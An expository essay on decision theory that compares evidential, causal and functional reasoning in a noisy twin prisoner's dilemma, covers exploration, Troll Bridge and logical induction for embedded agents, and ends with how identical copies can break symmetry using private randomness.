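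According to Kocurek, this is enough for most people, because they don't know which function they run, but not for an agent that is certain of its function and holds that fact fixed, as a program that can read its own source code might. For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The agent may then reason as though a contradiction were true, while the theorist describing it uses ordinary logic and assigns coherent probabilities. This answers Schwarz's worry about probability, but many reinterpretations are possible, and which are reasonable depends on context.

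Supposing that one prisoner had run a different function doesn't settle whether the twin would have done so too. If only the first prisoner's brain would have been different, cooperating gains nothing. The prisoner could instead treat learning that its function returns "cooperate" as evidence about the twin. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that this would also be evidence about any gene that correlates with cooperating, and the theory is supposed to ignore such genes. So the agent still needs the arrows in the diagram to work out what changes with its function.

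Schwarz would instead get cooperation by building causal agents that care about each other. Cooperating gives the twin $1,000,000 and costs the prisoner $1,000, so a prisoner that values the twin's money as much as its own counts this as a gain of $999,000, whatever the twin does and whether or not the two compute the same function.

### Flipping the finished acts

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) mentions a common objection to the twin dilemma, that the world is random and people rarely meet exact copies of themselves. To see how much randomness matters, suppose that both prisoners compute the same function without error, but each prisoner's choice then flips independently with probability e, for example because the prisoner presses the wrong button.

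A prisoner who uses evidential decision theory considers the probability q that the twin acted in the same way. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × q, and defecting has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000, so cooperating is better if q is above 0.5005.

The acts match if neither flips or both do, so if the prisoner starts with even odds on the shared output:

q = (1 − e)² + e² = (1 + (1 − 2e)²)/2

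This is above 0.5005 if (1 − 2e)² is above 0.001, so e must be below about 0.484. The prisoner has to assume the starting odds. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) makes a similar point, that evidential theory gives no answer in a prisoner's dilemma until someone specifies probabilities for the common causes of the two choices.

A functional prisoner chooses the shared output. If the output is "cooperate", the twin cooperates with probability 1 − e, and the prisoner defects by mistake with probability e. The expected payoff is $1,000,000 × (1 − e) + $1,000 × e. If the output is "defect", the two probabilities swap. Cooperating is therefore better by $999,000 × (1 − 2e), which is positive for every e below 0.5.

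| Flip probability e | Match probability q | Evidential value of cooperating | Evidential value of defecting | Value of the output "cooperate" | Value of the output "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.9802 | $980,200 | $20,800 | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | $820,000 | $181,000 | $900,100 | $100,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | $520,000 | $481,000 | $600,400 | $400,600 |
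| 0.49 | 0.5002 | $500,200 | $500,800 | $510,490 | $490,510 |

Noise affects the evidential prisoner more because it enters the reasoning twice. The prisoner infers the shared output from its own act, which noise may have flipped, and then infers the twin's act, which noise may also have flipped. The functional prisoner starts from the output, so only the twin's flip weakens the connection between that output and the twin's act. The two theories disagree in the last row.

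A causal prisoner defects throughout, because intending to defect gains $1,000 × (1 − 2e), or $800 if e is 0.1. But if a causal theorist could program both prisoners in advance, the program would cause both acts, and the theorist would choose "cooperate" for the same reason as the functional prisoner.

MacAskill accepts this kind of split, in which causal theory can judge that defecting is the right act but that it is better to be an agent that cooperates, for example if others can tell what sort of agent it is. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, from July 2026, reports that many people trace the deadlock over functional decision theory to a disagreement about what a decision theory is for. If they are right, the table cannot resolve the deadlock, because both sides can accept all its figures.

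Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends defecting with an example about pairs of embezzlers. If the pairs are random, cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average than defectors. Cooperators might do better if some groups of embezzlers were more cooperative than others and everyone were paired within their own group. But nobody chooses their group, so Neal still recommends defecting. Neal argues that anyone who feels this is wrong is objecting morally to the assumption that the embezzlers care only about themselves.

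Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one in which 90% cooperate and one in which 10% do, and each agent's partner comes from its own group. A cooperator's partner then cooperates 82% of the time and a defector's partner 18% of the time, so cooperators average $820,000 and defectors $181,000. The figures are the same for twins whose acts flip with probability 0.1. In both cases, evidential theory recommends cooperating and causal theory recommends defecting. Functional theory recommends cooperating with the twin but defecting against a partner from the same group, unless the group's members also share a decision function. A functional agent could not tell which case it was in from a record of how often the partners matched.

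### What an agent learns from its own flipped act

The evidential prisoner cooperated because it started with even odds on the shared output. Suppose instead that it has finished deliberating and knows that it intends to cooperate, so it knows that the twin does too. Its act can now differ from its intention only because of a flip, and its flip is independent of the twin's. If e is 0.1, the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the prisoner does. Cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $901,000, so evidential theory now recommends defecting. If the prisoner knows that it intends to defect, the values are $100,000 and $101,000, and the theory still recommends defecting.

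Without noise, this comparison would be undefined. A prisoner certain to cooperate gives defecting a probability of zero, so it cannot calculate what would be likely if it defected. A small chance that noise flips its choice makes the calculation possible, but the result describes what happens when it defects by accident, not when it decides to defect. Agents that sometimes act at random to explore face a similar difficulty.

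Yudkowsky and Soares show how badly this can go in their cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it intended, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a medical check. Suppose an evidential agent is certain that it will intend to take the $1. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had struck, for a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, which confirms its belief about itself. Causal and functional agents take the $100.

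An evidential prisoner can avoid the problem by evaluating its intentions instead of its finished acts. If it does not yet know what it will intend, intending to cooperate is evidence that the twin intends the same. Intending to cooperate is then worth $900,100 and intending to defect is worth $100,900, as they are for the functional prisoner. So whether an evidential prisoner cooperates depends on what it counts as its options and how much it knows about itself.

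Defenders of evidential theory have used the same effect to bring it closer to causal theory. Suppose the lesion that causes cancer also causes a craving, or "tickle". A smoker who notices the craving already knows about the lesion, so smoking provides no further evidence of it. Ellery Eells argued that rational agents always have such a signal, because anything that influences their choice must do so through their beliefs and desires, which they can know. In the noisy twin dilemma, the known intention plays the role of the tickle. Richard Jeffrey argued similarly that in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, by the end of deliberation, acting gives a prisoner little further evidence about the other's choice.

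However, deliberation may never reach that point, as Brian Skyrms showed for Newcomb's problem. The same thing can happen here. Let p be the prisoner's probability that the shared output is "cooperate", and let a = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, the probability that its own act turns out to be cooperation. The twin is then more likely to cooperate if the prisoner cooperates than if it defects, and the difference is:

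p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)² / (a(1 − a))

Cooperating is better if this difference is above 0.001. If e is 0.1, the difference is 0.64 if p is 0.5, 0.066 if p is 0.99, and 0.0007 if p is 0.9999. A prisoner that starts with p at 0.5 therefore becomes more confident that it will cooperate. But when p reaches about 0.99986, the two acts are equally good and deliberation stops, so the prisoner is almost sure that it will cooperate but never certain. A prisoner becomes certain that it will defect only if it starts with p below about 0.00014.

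Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent in Skyrms's model stops thinking too soon. Even if two acts seem equally good, the agent can learn more about what it will do by reflecting further on its beliefs and desires. If it keeps reflecting, its act provides less and less additional evidence, and in Newcomb's problem it ends up taking both boxes, as causal theory recommends.

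This result requires that the agent can eventually learn everything its act would reveal. It can fail if the agent thinks the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. David Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the two theories at their best, and that an agent influenced by hidden factors is not fully in control of its choice. In the twin dilemma, a hidden inclination shared by both prisoners would keep each one's choice as evidence about the other's. Independent slips would not, because they carry no information about the twin.

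The tickle defence does not help in every problem. In a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an honest predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the agent's house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that the house has no termites. It would do so even if it knew its own intentions perfectly, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

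### Errors before the output is fixed

Flipping a prisoner's finished act leaves the shared function intact, but noise inside the reasoning can change what the prisoner computes. Suppose each prisoner's reasoning fails independently with probability 0.2, and a prisoner whose reasoning fails in effect tosses a coin. Half of these tosses give the act the prisoner would have chosen anyway, so 10% of acts are wrong and the prisoners match 82% of the time. An observer who sees only the acts could not distinguish this from output flips with e = 0.1.

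But each prisoner must now consider whether it is still computing the shared function. The probability that both prisoners' reasoning is intact is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a prisoner cannot tell whether it is derailed, cooperating gains it $640,000 − $1,000 = $639,000 on average. If it knows that its own reasoning is intact, the average gain is $799,000. Cooperating remains better until the probability that both are intact falls below 0.001, which would require errors to derail each prisoner about 97% of the time.

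An internal error of a few hundred dollars in a comparison between $1,000,000 and $1,000 doesn't change the choice. An error that makes a prisoner forget that the other is a twin would always push it towards defecting. If each prisoner independently has this error with probability 0.2, their choices match 68% of the time when the shared answer is "cooperate" and always when it is "defect". Output flips that are equally likely in both directions would give the same match rate for both answers, so an observer who knew the shared answer in each case could tell this kind of internal noise from output noise.

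Internal noise also makes the choice of algorithm matter. Suppose each prisoner cooperates if twice a stored number x is at most 15, and x is 7. One prisoner fetches x twice and adds the results, while the other fetches x once and doubles it. Without errors, both get 14 and cooperate. If the first fetch is too high by 1 for both, the adding prisoner gets 15 and cooperates, but the doubling prisoner gets 16 and defects. Two adding prisoners with the same fault would still agree. An error that flipped the finished act would affect the mixed pair and the matching pair in the same way, because it happens after the calculation.

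A similar distinction applies in Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates the person choosing. Neal argues that the person can't tell whether they are real or simulated. If they are simulated, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real box. If they are real, taking one box costs them $1,000. If both are equally likely, taking one box gains $499,500 on average, so even causal decision theory recommends it, provided that the simulated person cares about the real one.

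Neal notes that even if the simulation is very accurate, prediction errors might come from a careless assistant who fills the boxes wrongly. If the assistant makes a mistake with probability f, the simulation's choice still affects what is in the box, and taking one box is better for any f below 0.4995. If errors inside the simulation are large enough, however, the simulated person's experience may no longer resemble the real person's, and the person choosing could tell which one they are.

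This argument does not give causal prisoners a reason to cooperate. Both twins are real and each collects its own payoff, so a selfish prisoner still gains $1,000 by defecting, even if it does not know which twin it is.

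## Acting at random to learn what each action would lead to

Any agent that can work out its own choice gives every other action a probability of zero, so it cannot calculate where those actions would lead. The prisoner who was certain of cooperating had this problem, but it arises even without a twin or predictor. One remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability to learn the consequences.

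### The choice between $5 and $10

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show how an agent that reasons about its own program can go wrong. The agent cares only about money and searches for proofs about what each act would earn. It takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 earns $5 and taking the $10 earns $0, and otherwise it takes the $10.

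Suppose there is a proof that taking the $5 earns $5 and taking the $10 earns $0. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Further thought does not help, because the false answer is about an action the agent never takes.

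Agents that work with probabilities can get stuck in a similar way. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as claims about what a program will output, before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets the prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

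In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes an agent that consults a market to choose between $5 and $10. One trader, who starts with most of the money in the market, bets that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10, and the agent takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the market refunds the bet, and the trader can make it again in the next round. The trader never loses money, so the false price can last forever.

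An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own act can estimate what each act would lead to, but the estimate is often bad. As in the cosmic ray problem, the agent may estimate the results of a hardware failure instead of a choice. Small probabilities also magnify errors, as *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out, because the agent divides by the probability of an act to find what is likely given that act. An error of 0.0005 before the division becomes 0.001 if the act has probability 0.5, but 0.5 if the act has probability 0.001.

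### How exploration works

Garrabrant's exploring agent follows three rules in order:

1. If the probability of taking the $5 is below ε, take the $5.
2. If the probability of taking the $10 is below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher expected payoff.

The agent gets its randomness from its own predictions, by taking any action it is too confident it won't take. If ε is 0.01, it takes each bill in at least about 1% of rounds. The rich trader now loses the bet each time the agent takes the $10, and eventually runs out of money. The agent then takes the $10 in about 99% of rounds and earns 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 on average.

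The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it knew that it was not exploring in a given round, it could treat the exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them. It may explore less often over time, but it has to keep exploring within every easily described set of rounds. Otherwise, a false belief about only rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on could go uncorrected.

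Agents that search for proofs have a similar safeguard, known as the chicken rule. If such an agent proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, so it never has to carry out the rule.

Exploration is dangerous if some acts are irreversible. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of randomly pressing a given button at each decision, it has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 decisions and a 99% chance within 5,000. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward near the ground as examples of acts nobody should try at random.

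Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured the harm from exploration in a simple gambling task. An agent chose repeatedly between two arms, one of which paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also sometimes cost 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and the agents knew it, an agent that always chose the arm with the highest expected payoff had a catastrophe rate of 4%. An agent that explored by Thompson sampling had a rate of 7.5%. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if that hypothesis were true.

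A third agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. Its catastrophe rate was also 4%, although it did not know how common risky worlds were. But when 99% of worlds were safe, its caution meant that it typically earned about 40 less in total than an agent with full knowledge would have, while an agent that knew the odds and did not explore fell short by only 0.4.

An agent can reduce the danger by experimenting only when the information seems worth the risk, or by asking a person before doing anything that might be irreversible. It could also simulate simpler agents and learn from their random acts. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant warned that learning from simulations works well only if the rest of the world doesn't also respond to what happens in them.

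### Cutting ties by randomising

An exploratory act works like the coin toss in a randomised trial. In the lesion example, people who choose to smoke get cancer more often than people who choose not to. If a coin decides who smokes, smokers and non-smokers have the lesion equally often, so they get cancer equally often. An evidential agent that learned from its own random acts would therefore conclude that smoking is harmless, as a causal agent does.

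A commenter on Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) described this as cutting ties. An agent ties its act to a prediction of that act if it computes the prediction and then follows it, and cuts the tie if it does the opposite. Exploration cuts every tie it can, and the agent treats whatever still correlates with its act as depending on it. Having $10 still correlates with taking the $10 bill, so the agent counts it as a consequence, but it doesn't count the lesion as a consequence of smoking because the two no longer correlate.

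Exploring at random breaks the link between an agent's action and other agents' predictions of it, which is useful if the link was unwanted. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player does better if the opponent cannot predict the next move. But exploration also breaks the link when an agent would benefit from being predictable. A player in a prisoner's dilemma may want to be predictable, because a partner might cooperate only after foreseeing that the player will cooperate.

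Garrabrant argued that giving an agent private random bits, with a promise that they affect nothing else, amounts to giving it causal decision theory's answer to "what if I did otherwise?" For example, in Garrabrant's version of the $5 and $10 choice, two copies of an agent each choose an amount, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both usually take the $5, and each explores by taking the $10 with probability 0.01. If their random numbers are private, taking the $10 earns 0.01 × $10 = $0.10 on average, and taking the $5 earns 0.99 × $5 = $4.95. Both learn to avoid the $10, although they would each get $10 if they switched together. If they shared their random numbers, they would always explore together and discover that the $10 is better.

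### What an explorer learns in Newcomb's problem

Suppose an exploring agent faces Newcomb's problem many times. The predictor foresees the agent's usual choice but not when it will explore, so the contents of the closed box depend only on the usual choice.

| Usual act | Closed box | Usual payoff | Exploratory act | Exploratory payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Full | $1,000,000 | Take both | $1,001,000 |
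| Take both | Empty | $1,000 | Take one box | $0 |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in each row. An agent that initially takes one box discovers this when it explores, and starts taking both. The predictor notices the change and leaves the closed box empty. When the agent then explores by taking one box, it gets nothing, which confirms that it should take both. It ends up with about $1,000 a round instead of $1,000,000.

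The agent correctly measures the payoffs it gets when it surprises the predictor, but it needs to know what would happen if it became an agent that reliably takes one box.

Garrabrant gives a version in which the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. The agent takes a $5 or $10 bill and also receives a bonus, which we can set at $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the $5. If it takes the $5 in 99% of rounds, it usually gets $5 + $99 = $104, but gets $109 when it explores by taking the $10. If it takes the $10 in 99% of rounds, it usually gets $10 + $1 = $11, but gets $6 when it explores by taking the $5. The $10 always looks better by $5, so the agent settles on taking it and usually gets $11 instead of $104.

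The result changes if the predictor can foresee exploration. In the original problem, suppose it foresees a fraction s of the exploratory acts and otherwise predicts the usual act. If the agent usually takes both boxes, an exploratory choice of one box earns $1,000,000 × s on average, while taking both earns $1,000. One box therefore looks better if s is above 0.001. The threshold is the same if the agent usually takes one box, so the agent would learn to take one box even if the predictor could foresee only 1% of exploratory acts.

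Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that agents that learn a value for each act and favour acts with high values can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only acts that are best given that the agent has that policy. Taking only one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would earn more by taking both.

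The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent explores by defecting, the opponent does not predict it and still cooperates, so defecting looks profitable. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it. As with the twins' independently flipped acts, an accidental defection shows nothing about what the opponent would do if the agent meant to defect.

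*Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished and so look like a good idea, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant who was consistently willing to steal.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent earns 0.5 by staying on its side of a river and 1 by crossing a bridge safely. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent earns 0.

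How well a simple learner does depends on its initial guess. Suppose it estimates the value of crossing by averaging that guess with the payoffs from its past crossings. If the guess is 0.4, it normally stays and crosses only when exploring. Each of these crossings earns 0, so after four the estimate is 0.4/5 = 0.08. If the guess is 0.6, the learner crosses deliberately and earns 1, which raises the estimate to 0.8, so it keeps crossing. If 1% of its crossings are exploratory, the estimate settles at 0.99.

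An agent that also reasons about its own program fails whatever it believes at the start. *Troll Bridge*, Demski's account of results by Sam Eisenstat, explains why. In this version the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent. With the payoffs above, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing earns 0. It can also prove that staying earns 0.5.
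2. If it crosses anyway, crossing cannot have looked better. Either it is exploring or its logic is inconsistent.
3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing earns 0.
4. A proof that crossing earns 0 would therefore make it true that crossing earns 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing earns 0, so it stays.

The agent does not weigh a small risk against a large gain. Even if it earned 0.4999 when the bridge blew up, it would refuse to cross when crossing would have earned 1. An exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for many rounds, then find the proof and stop crossing.

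One commenter considered this sensible, since an agent that crossed would show that its logic was inconsistent. Demski compared the agent to a chess player, who has to work out a move's consequences without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player may reject a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player rejects it. The comparison is apt because the argument doesn't show that a deliberate crossing would be dangerous.

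*Musings on Exploration* objects that the problem is unfair. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, and the troll punishes agents for using them. Similar trolls could defeat most methods of balancing exploration against immediate reward, so we should not expect any agent to do well. This is a good defence of the simple learner, which loses every time it tries the bridge, but a weaker defence of the agent that stops after crossing safely many times.

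*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) changes the betting market to block step 4. In standard logical induction, once a proof appears, traders can buy unlimited amounts of the bets it supports without risk, which can move prices enough to decide what the agent does. The modified market limits how much each trader can buy at a time. A rich trader that buys bets on a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents can then keep the expected value of crossing above 0.505, slightly more than the 0.5 for staying, so the agent crosses except when it explores. But the argument relies on an unproved conjecture about when gamblers go broke, and someone has to give that trader enough money at the start. The paper's author called the method "horribly hacky" and expected the real solution to drop exploration steps altogether.

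### Exploration that others can foresee

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski suggested that an agent could explore in a way that others can predict. For example, it might take one box in every hundredth round of Newcomb's problem. The predictor would foresee this and fill the box, and the agent would learn that reliably taking one box earns $1,000,000.

Acting at random creates two new problems. If the agent can foresee its exploration, it again gives the other action a probability of zero. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, so the agent learns not to cooperate.

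To address the second problem, Demski proposed exploring over policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that turns a prediction about the other player into a probability of cooperating. A player following the NicerBot policy cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to, for example 61% of the time when it expects 60%. Two players who follow this policy push each other up to full cooperation.

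An opponent who understands the rule also has a reason to cooperate. With the twins' payoffs, cooperating 10 percentage points more often costs the opponent $100 on average, but it makes NicerBot cooperate 10 percentage points more often, which is worth $100,000. If exploration occasionally selects NicerBot and the opponent can see this, the agent should learn that the policy pays well.

But Demski found that many opponents would not respond this way. Causal and evidential agents based on logical induction would defect against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might refuse to cooperate until the agent adopted an even more generous rule, which would train the agent to give more away.

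For the first problem, Demski suggested that the agent choose its policy at an early stage of reasoning. At that stage it cannot foresee its own exploration, so it can still compare policies. Other agents that have thought for longer can foresee which policy it will explore. After choosing, the agent continues reasoning and uses its later beliefs to carry out the policy.

This helps with Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing time than the predictor. The agent can work out the prediction before it chooses. Once it knows the prediction, taking both boxes pays more either way, so it takes both, and a predictor that understands this reasoning leaves the closed box empty. But if the agent commits early to taking only the closed box, whatever it later calculates, the predictor can foresee this and fill the box. The agent can make this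 commitment without knowing the prediction, as long as it trusts that the predictor is usually right, and logical induction can learn such trust.

An agent that relies only on proofs has more difficulty. It would have to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to check that the predictor's proofs are sound. Demski thought it very unlikely that any moment satisfies both conditions.

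It is also unclear how early an agent using logical induction should choose its policy. It may commit to a bad policy if it chooses while its beliefs are still poor, but if it waits too long, the predictor may not be able to foresee the choice. The early stage also cannot consider every possible response to every later belief, so someone has to choose a smaller set of policies for it to compare. Demski did not have a precise rule for choosing the time or the set of policies.

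### Using later knowledge without learning one's own act

Nisan tried to combine early and late beliefs in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018). Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics that limits how much anyone can learn from them about a single person. Nisan's agent similarly limits how much its later knowledge reveals about its own act.

The agent uses its early beliefs to judge what would follow from each act, because it formed them before it knew which act it would choose. It then adds what it has since learned about another quantity, as long as that quantity was independent of the act under its early beliefs. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early beliefs connect taking one box with finding it full. The agent can keep that connection and still use what it later learns about something unrelated, such as whether the money in the transparent box is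 counterfeit.

*Counterfactuals, thick and thin* (Nisan, 2018) gives an example that shows one difficulty with relying on independence. Someone guesses that a fair coin will land heads, and it lands tails. We would normally say that if they had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But if we hold fixed the fact that the guess was wrong, the coin would have landed heads. The result of the toss and whether the guess is wrong are both independent of the guess, so independence does not determine which of them to hold fixed. We hold the result fixed because we know that a guess does not affect the coin, but logical induction supplies only probabilities, not a causal model that includes this fact. Nisan later added a notice that the post has major flaws.

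Nisan then built a framework in which the agent must make this choice itself. Each round has a hidden state, and with a small probability ε a random act overrides the agent's choice. The agent's observation encodes both the state and whether an override will happen. If the agent accepted all this information, it would know when it was not exploring, and the other acts would again have probability zero.

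Suppose the observation means "rain, no override" and the agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella. It keeps the information about rain but sets aside the information about the override, so it can consider what happens on rainy days when an override makes it leave the umbrella at home. But the agent isn't told which observations describe the same weather, so it might wrongly match this rainy day with sunny days that had an override. It chooses the match with the highest expected payoff according to the beliefs it held before the observation.

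Nisan proved that this agent earns as much as any agent in the framework can. It gets the payoff of the best act for each state when there is no override, and the average payoff over all acts when there is one. For example, suppose carrying an umbrella always earns 0.6, while going without one earns 1 in the sun and 0 in the rain. If sun and rain are equally likely and overrides are very rare, the agent earns about (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

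Nisan also proved that the agent's estimate for the act it takes is usually accurate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the error is less than 4√ε with probability at least 1 − √ε. For ε = 0.0001, the error is below 0.04 at least 99% of the time. For ε = 0.01, the guarantee weakens to an error below 0.4 at least 90% of the time.

These results require the payoff to depend only on the state and the act, so the framework excludes a troll that cares why the agent crossed the bridge and a predictor that fails to predict exploratory acts. Nisan expected the agent to be afraid of the bridge in a version with the troll, and did not know how it would behave in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

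### Answers that proofs do not dictate

By 2021, Demski no longer wanted to force agents to explore. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares beliefs about what an act would lead to with ordinary probabilities. The rules of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but they do not determine how likely rain is. Demski suggested that beliefs about the acts an agent does not take must likewise follow a few rules, which still allow many different beliefs. One rule is that the agent's belief about the act it does take must match what happens.

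This offers a way across Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent expects to earn 1 by crossing, and need not change that expectation even if it finds a proof that crossing earns 0. Step 2 of the argument then fails, since the agent might cross because crossing looks better. The troll would leave the bridge intact, so the agent never finds the proof, and its expectation is correct.

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent's expectations differ from what the agent can prove. Demski replied that this would punish every way of deciding except the one that already refuses to cross. No agent could then cross safely, so refusing would no longer be a mistake.

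Demski argues that if an agent's beliefs about what an act would lead to differ from its beliefs about what is likely given that act, someone can offer it bets that it will accept but that guarantee it a loss. So the two kinds of belief should agree in real situations, even though a proof about one should not automatically change the other.

It is hard to make an agent learn beliefs that agree in this way. Demski considers Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the closed box. On a physical hypothesis, the contents do not depend on the act. On a logical hypothesis, they match it. If the agent thinks that it is 50% likely to take one box, the hypotheses give these expected payoffs:

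| Hypothesis | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | $5 | $6 |
| Logical | $10 | $1 |

Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. If most of the market still accepts the physical hypothesis, the market concludes that the closed box was full and that taking both boxes would have earned $11. The agent did not take both, so no observation contradicts this conclusion. Traders who bet that taking both would earn $1 probably lose their money, even though they were right about the problem.

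One solution would be to refund all bets on actions the agent does not take. But proofs change the prices of ordinary bets of this kind, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski hoped for a kind of bet that avoids both problems but had not constructed one.

Without forced exploration, the agent would try an action only if it expected the information to outweigh any loss from trying it. It would have no reason to press a button that it believes might destroy the world. But if it wrongly feared a harmless button, it might never discover the mistake.

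### Agents that predict their own acts

Recent work still studies agents that predict their own acts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. The original AIXI predicts only what it will observe, while their version uses one probability distribution for both its observations and its acts.

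Wyeth and Hutter tested it on a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of acts, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the act. Rescaling its predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes this for environments without randomness. But in the proof of failure, an adversary chooses the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

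In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents also evaluate an act by what is likely given that they take it. This allows kinds of cooperation that causal reasoning does not, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate such conditional probabilities. But such agents still need an extra assumption about acts they assign zero probability.

Aryal and colleagues avoid that question by having the agent compare whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, which uses the same $1 and $10 as Demski's example, the agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and fills the closed box with probability:

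q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's expected payoff is $10 × q + $1 × (1 − p). Raising p increases this if 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, so the agent should always take one box if α is above 0.55. With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.5005. In simulations, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy.

The agent did not have to explore, because Aryal and colleagues told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An agent that did not know the accuracy could learn it by trying different values of p, but only if the predictor saw each new policy before filling the box.

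## Making identical copies act differently

Private random numbers kept Garrabrant's two copies from switching to the $10 bill together. But such numbers are useful when copies need to act differently, for example when two identical robots must not enter the same narrow corridor.

### Two copies and two options

Suppose two copies of an agent each choose A or B without communicating. Each earns $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. How much they earn depends on the input each receives before choosing.

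| What the copies receive | What happens | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| The same input and no randomness | They always match | $0 |
| One shared coin toss | Both see the same result, so they always match | $0 |
| A private coin toss each | They differ half the time | $5 |
| The labels 1 and 2, with the rule that 1 takes A and 2 takes B | They always differ | $10 |

Two copies that each flip a private coin are most likely to act differently when the coin is fair. If each copy chooses A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for p = 0.5 but only 0.18 for p = 0.9.

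The coins also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong in software. Many programs use a pseudo-random generator, a formula that calculates each "random" number from a stored state. In an email discussion about copies, Finney (2002) pointed out that duplicating an agent can duplicate this state too. Both copies then draw the same numbers, so the coins can't make them act differently. A long run of matches is a sign of this failure, because independent fair coins would match 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

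If the copies earned $10 for matching instead, they would succeed every time. In ordinary game theory, the matching and mismatching games are the same game, because swapping the names A and B for one player turns one into the other. For identical copies the games are different, since both copies read the same names. Swapping the names for only one copy would give it a different input, which the copies could use to choose differently.

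Letting the copies talk does not help by itself, because each sends exactly the message it receives. It does help if each copy also has a private coin. Each can toss its coin ten times, read the results as a binary number and send it to the other. The copy with the smaller number takes A and the other takes B. If the numbers are equal, each tosses once more to choose between A and B. They fail only if both the numbers and the last tosses match, a 1 in 2,048 chance, so each earns about $9.995 on average.

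### More copies and more attempts

If three copies each choose at random among three options, they all choose differently in 6 of the 27 possible cases, or 2/9 of the time. With ten copies and ten options, the chance is only about 0.04%.

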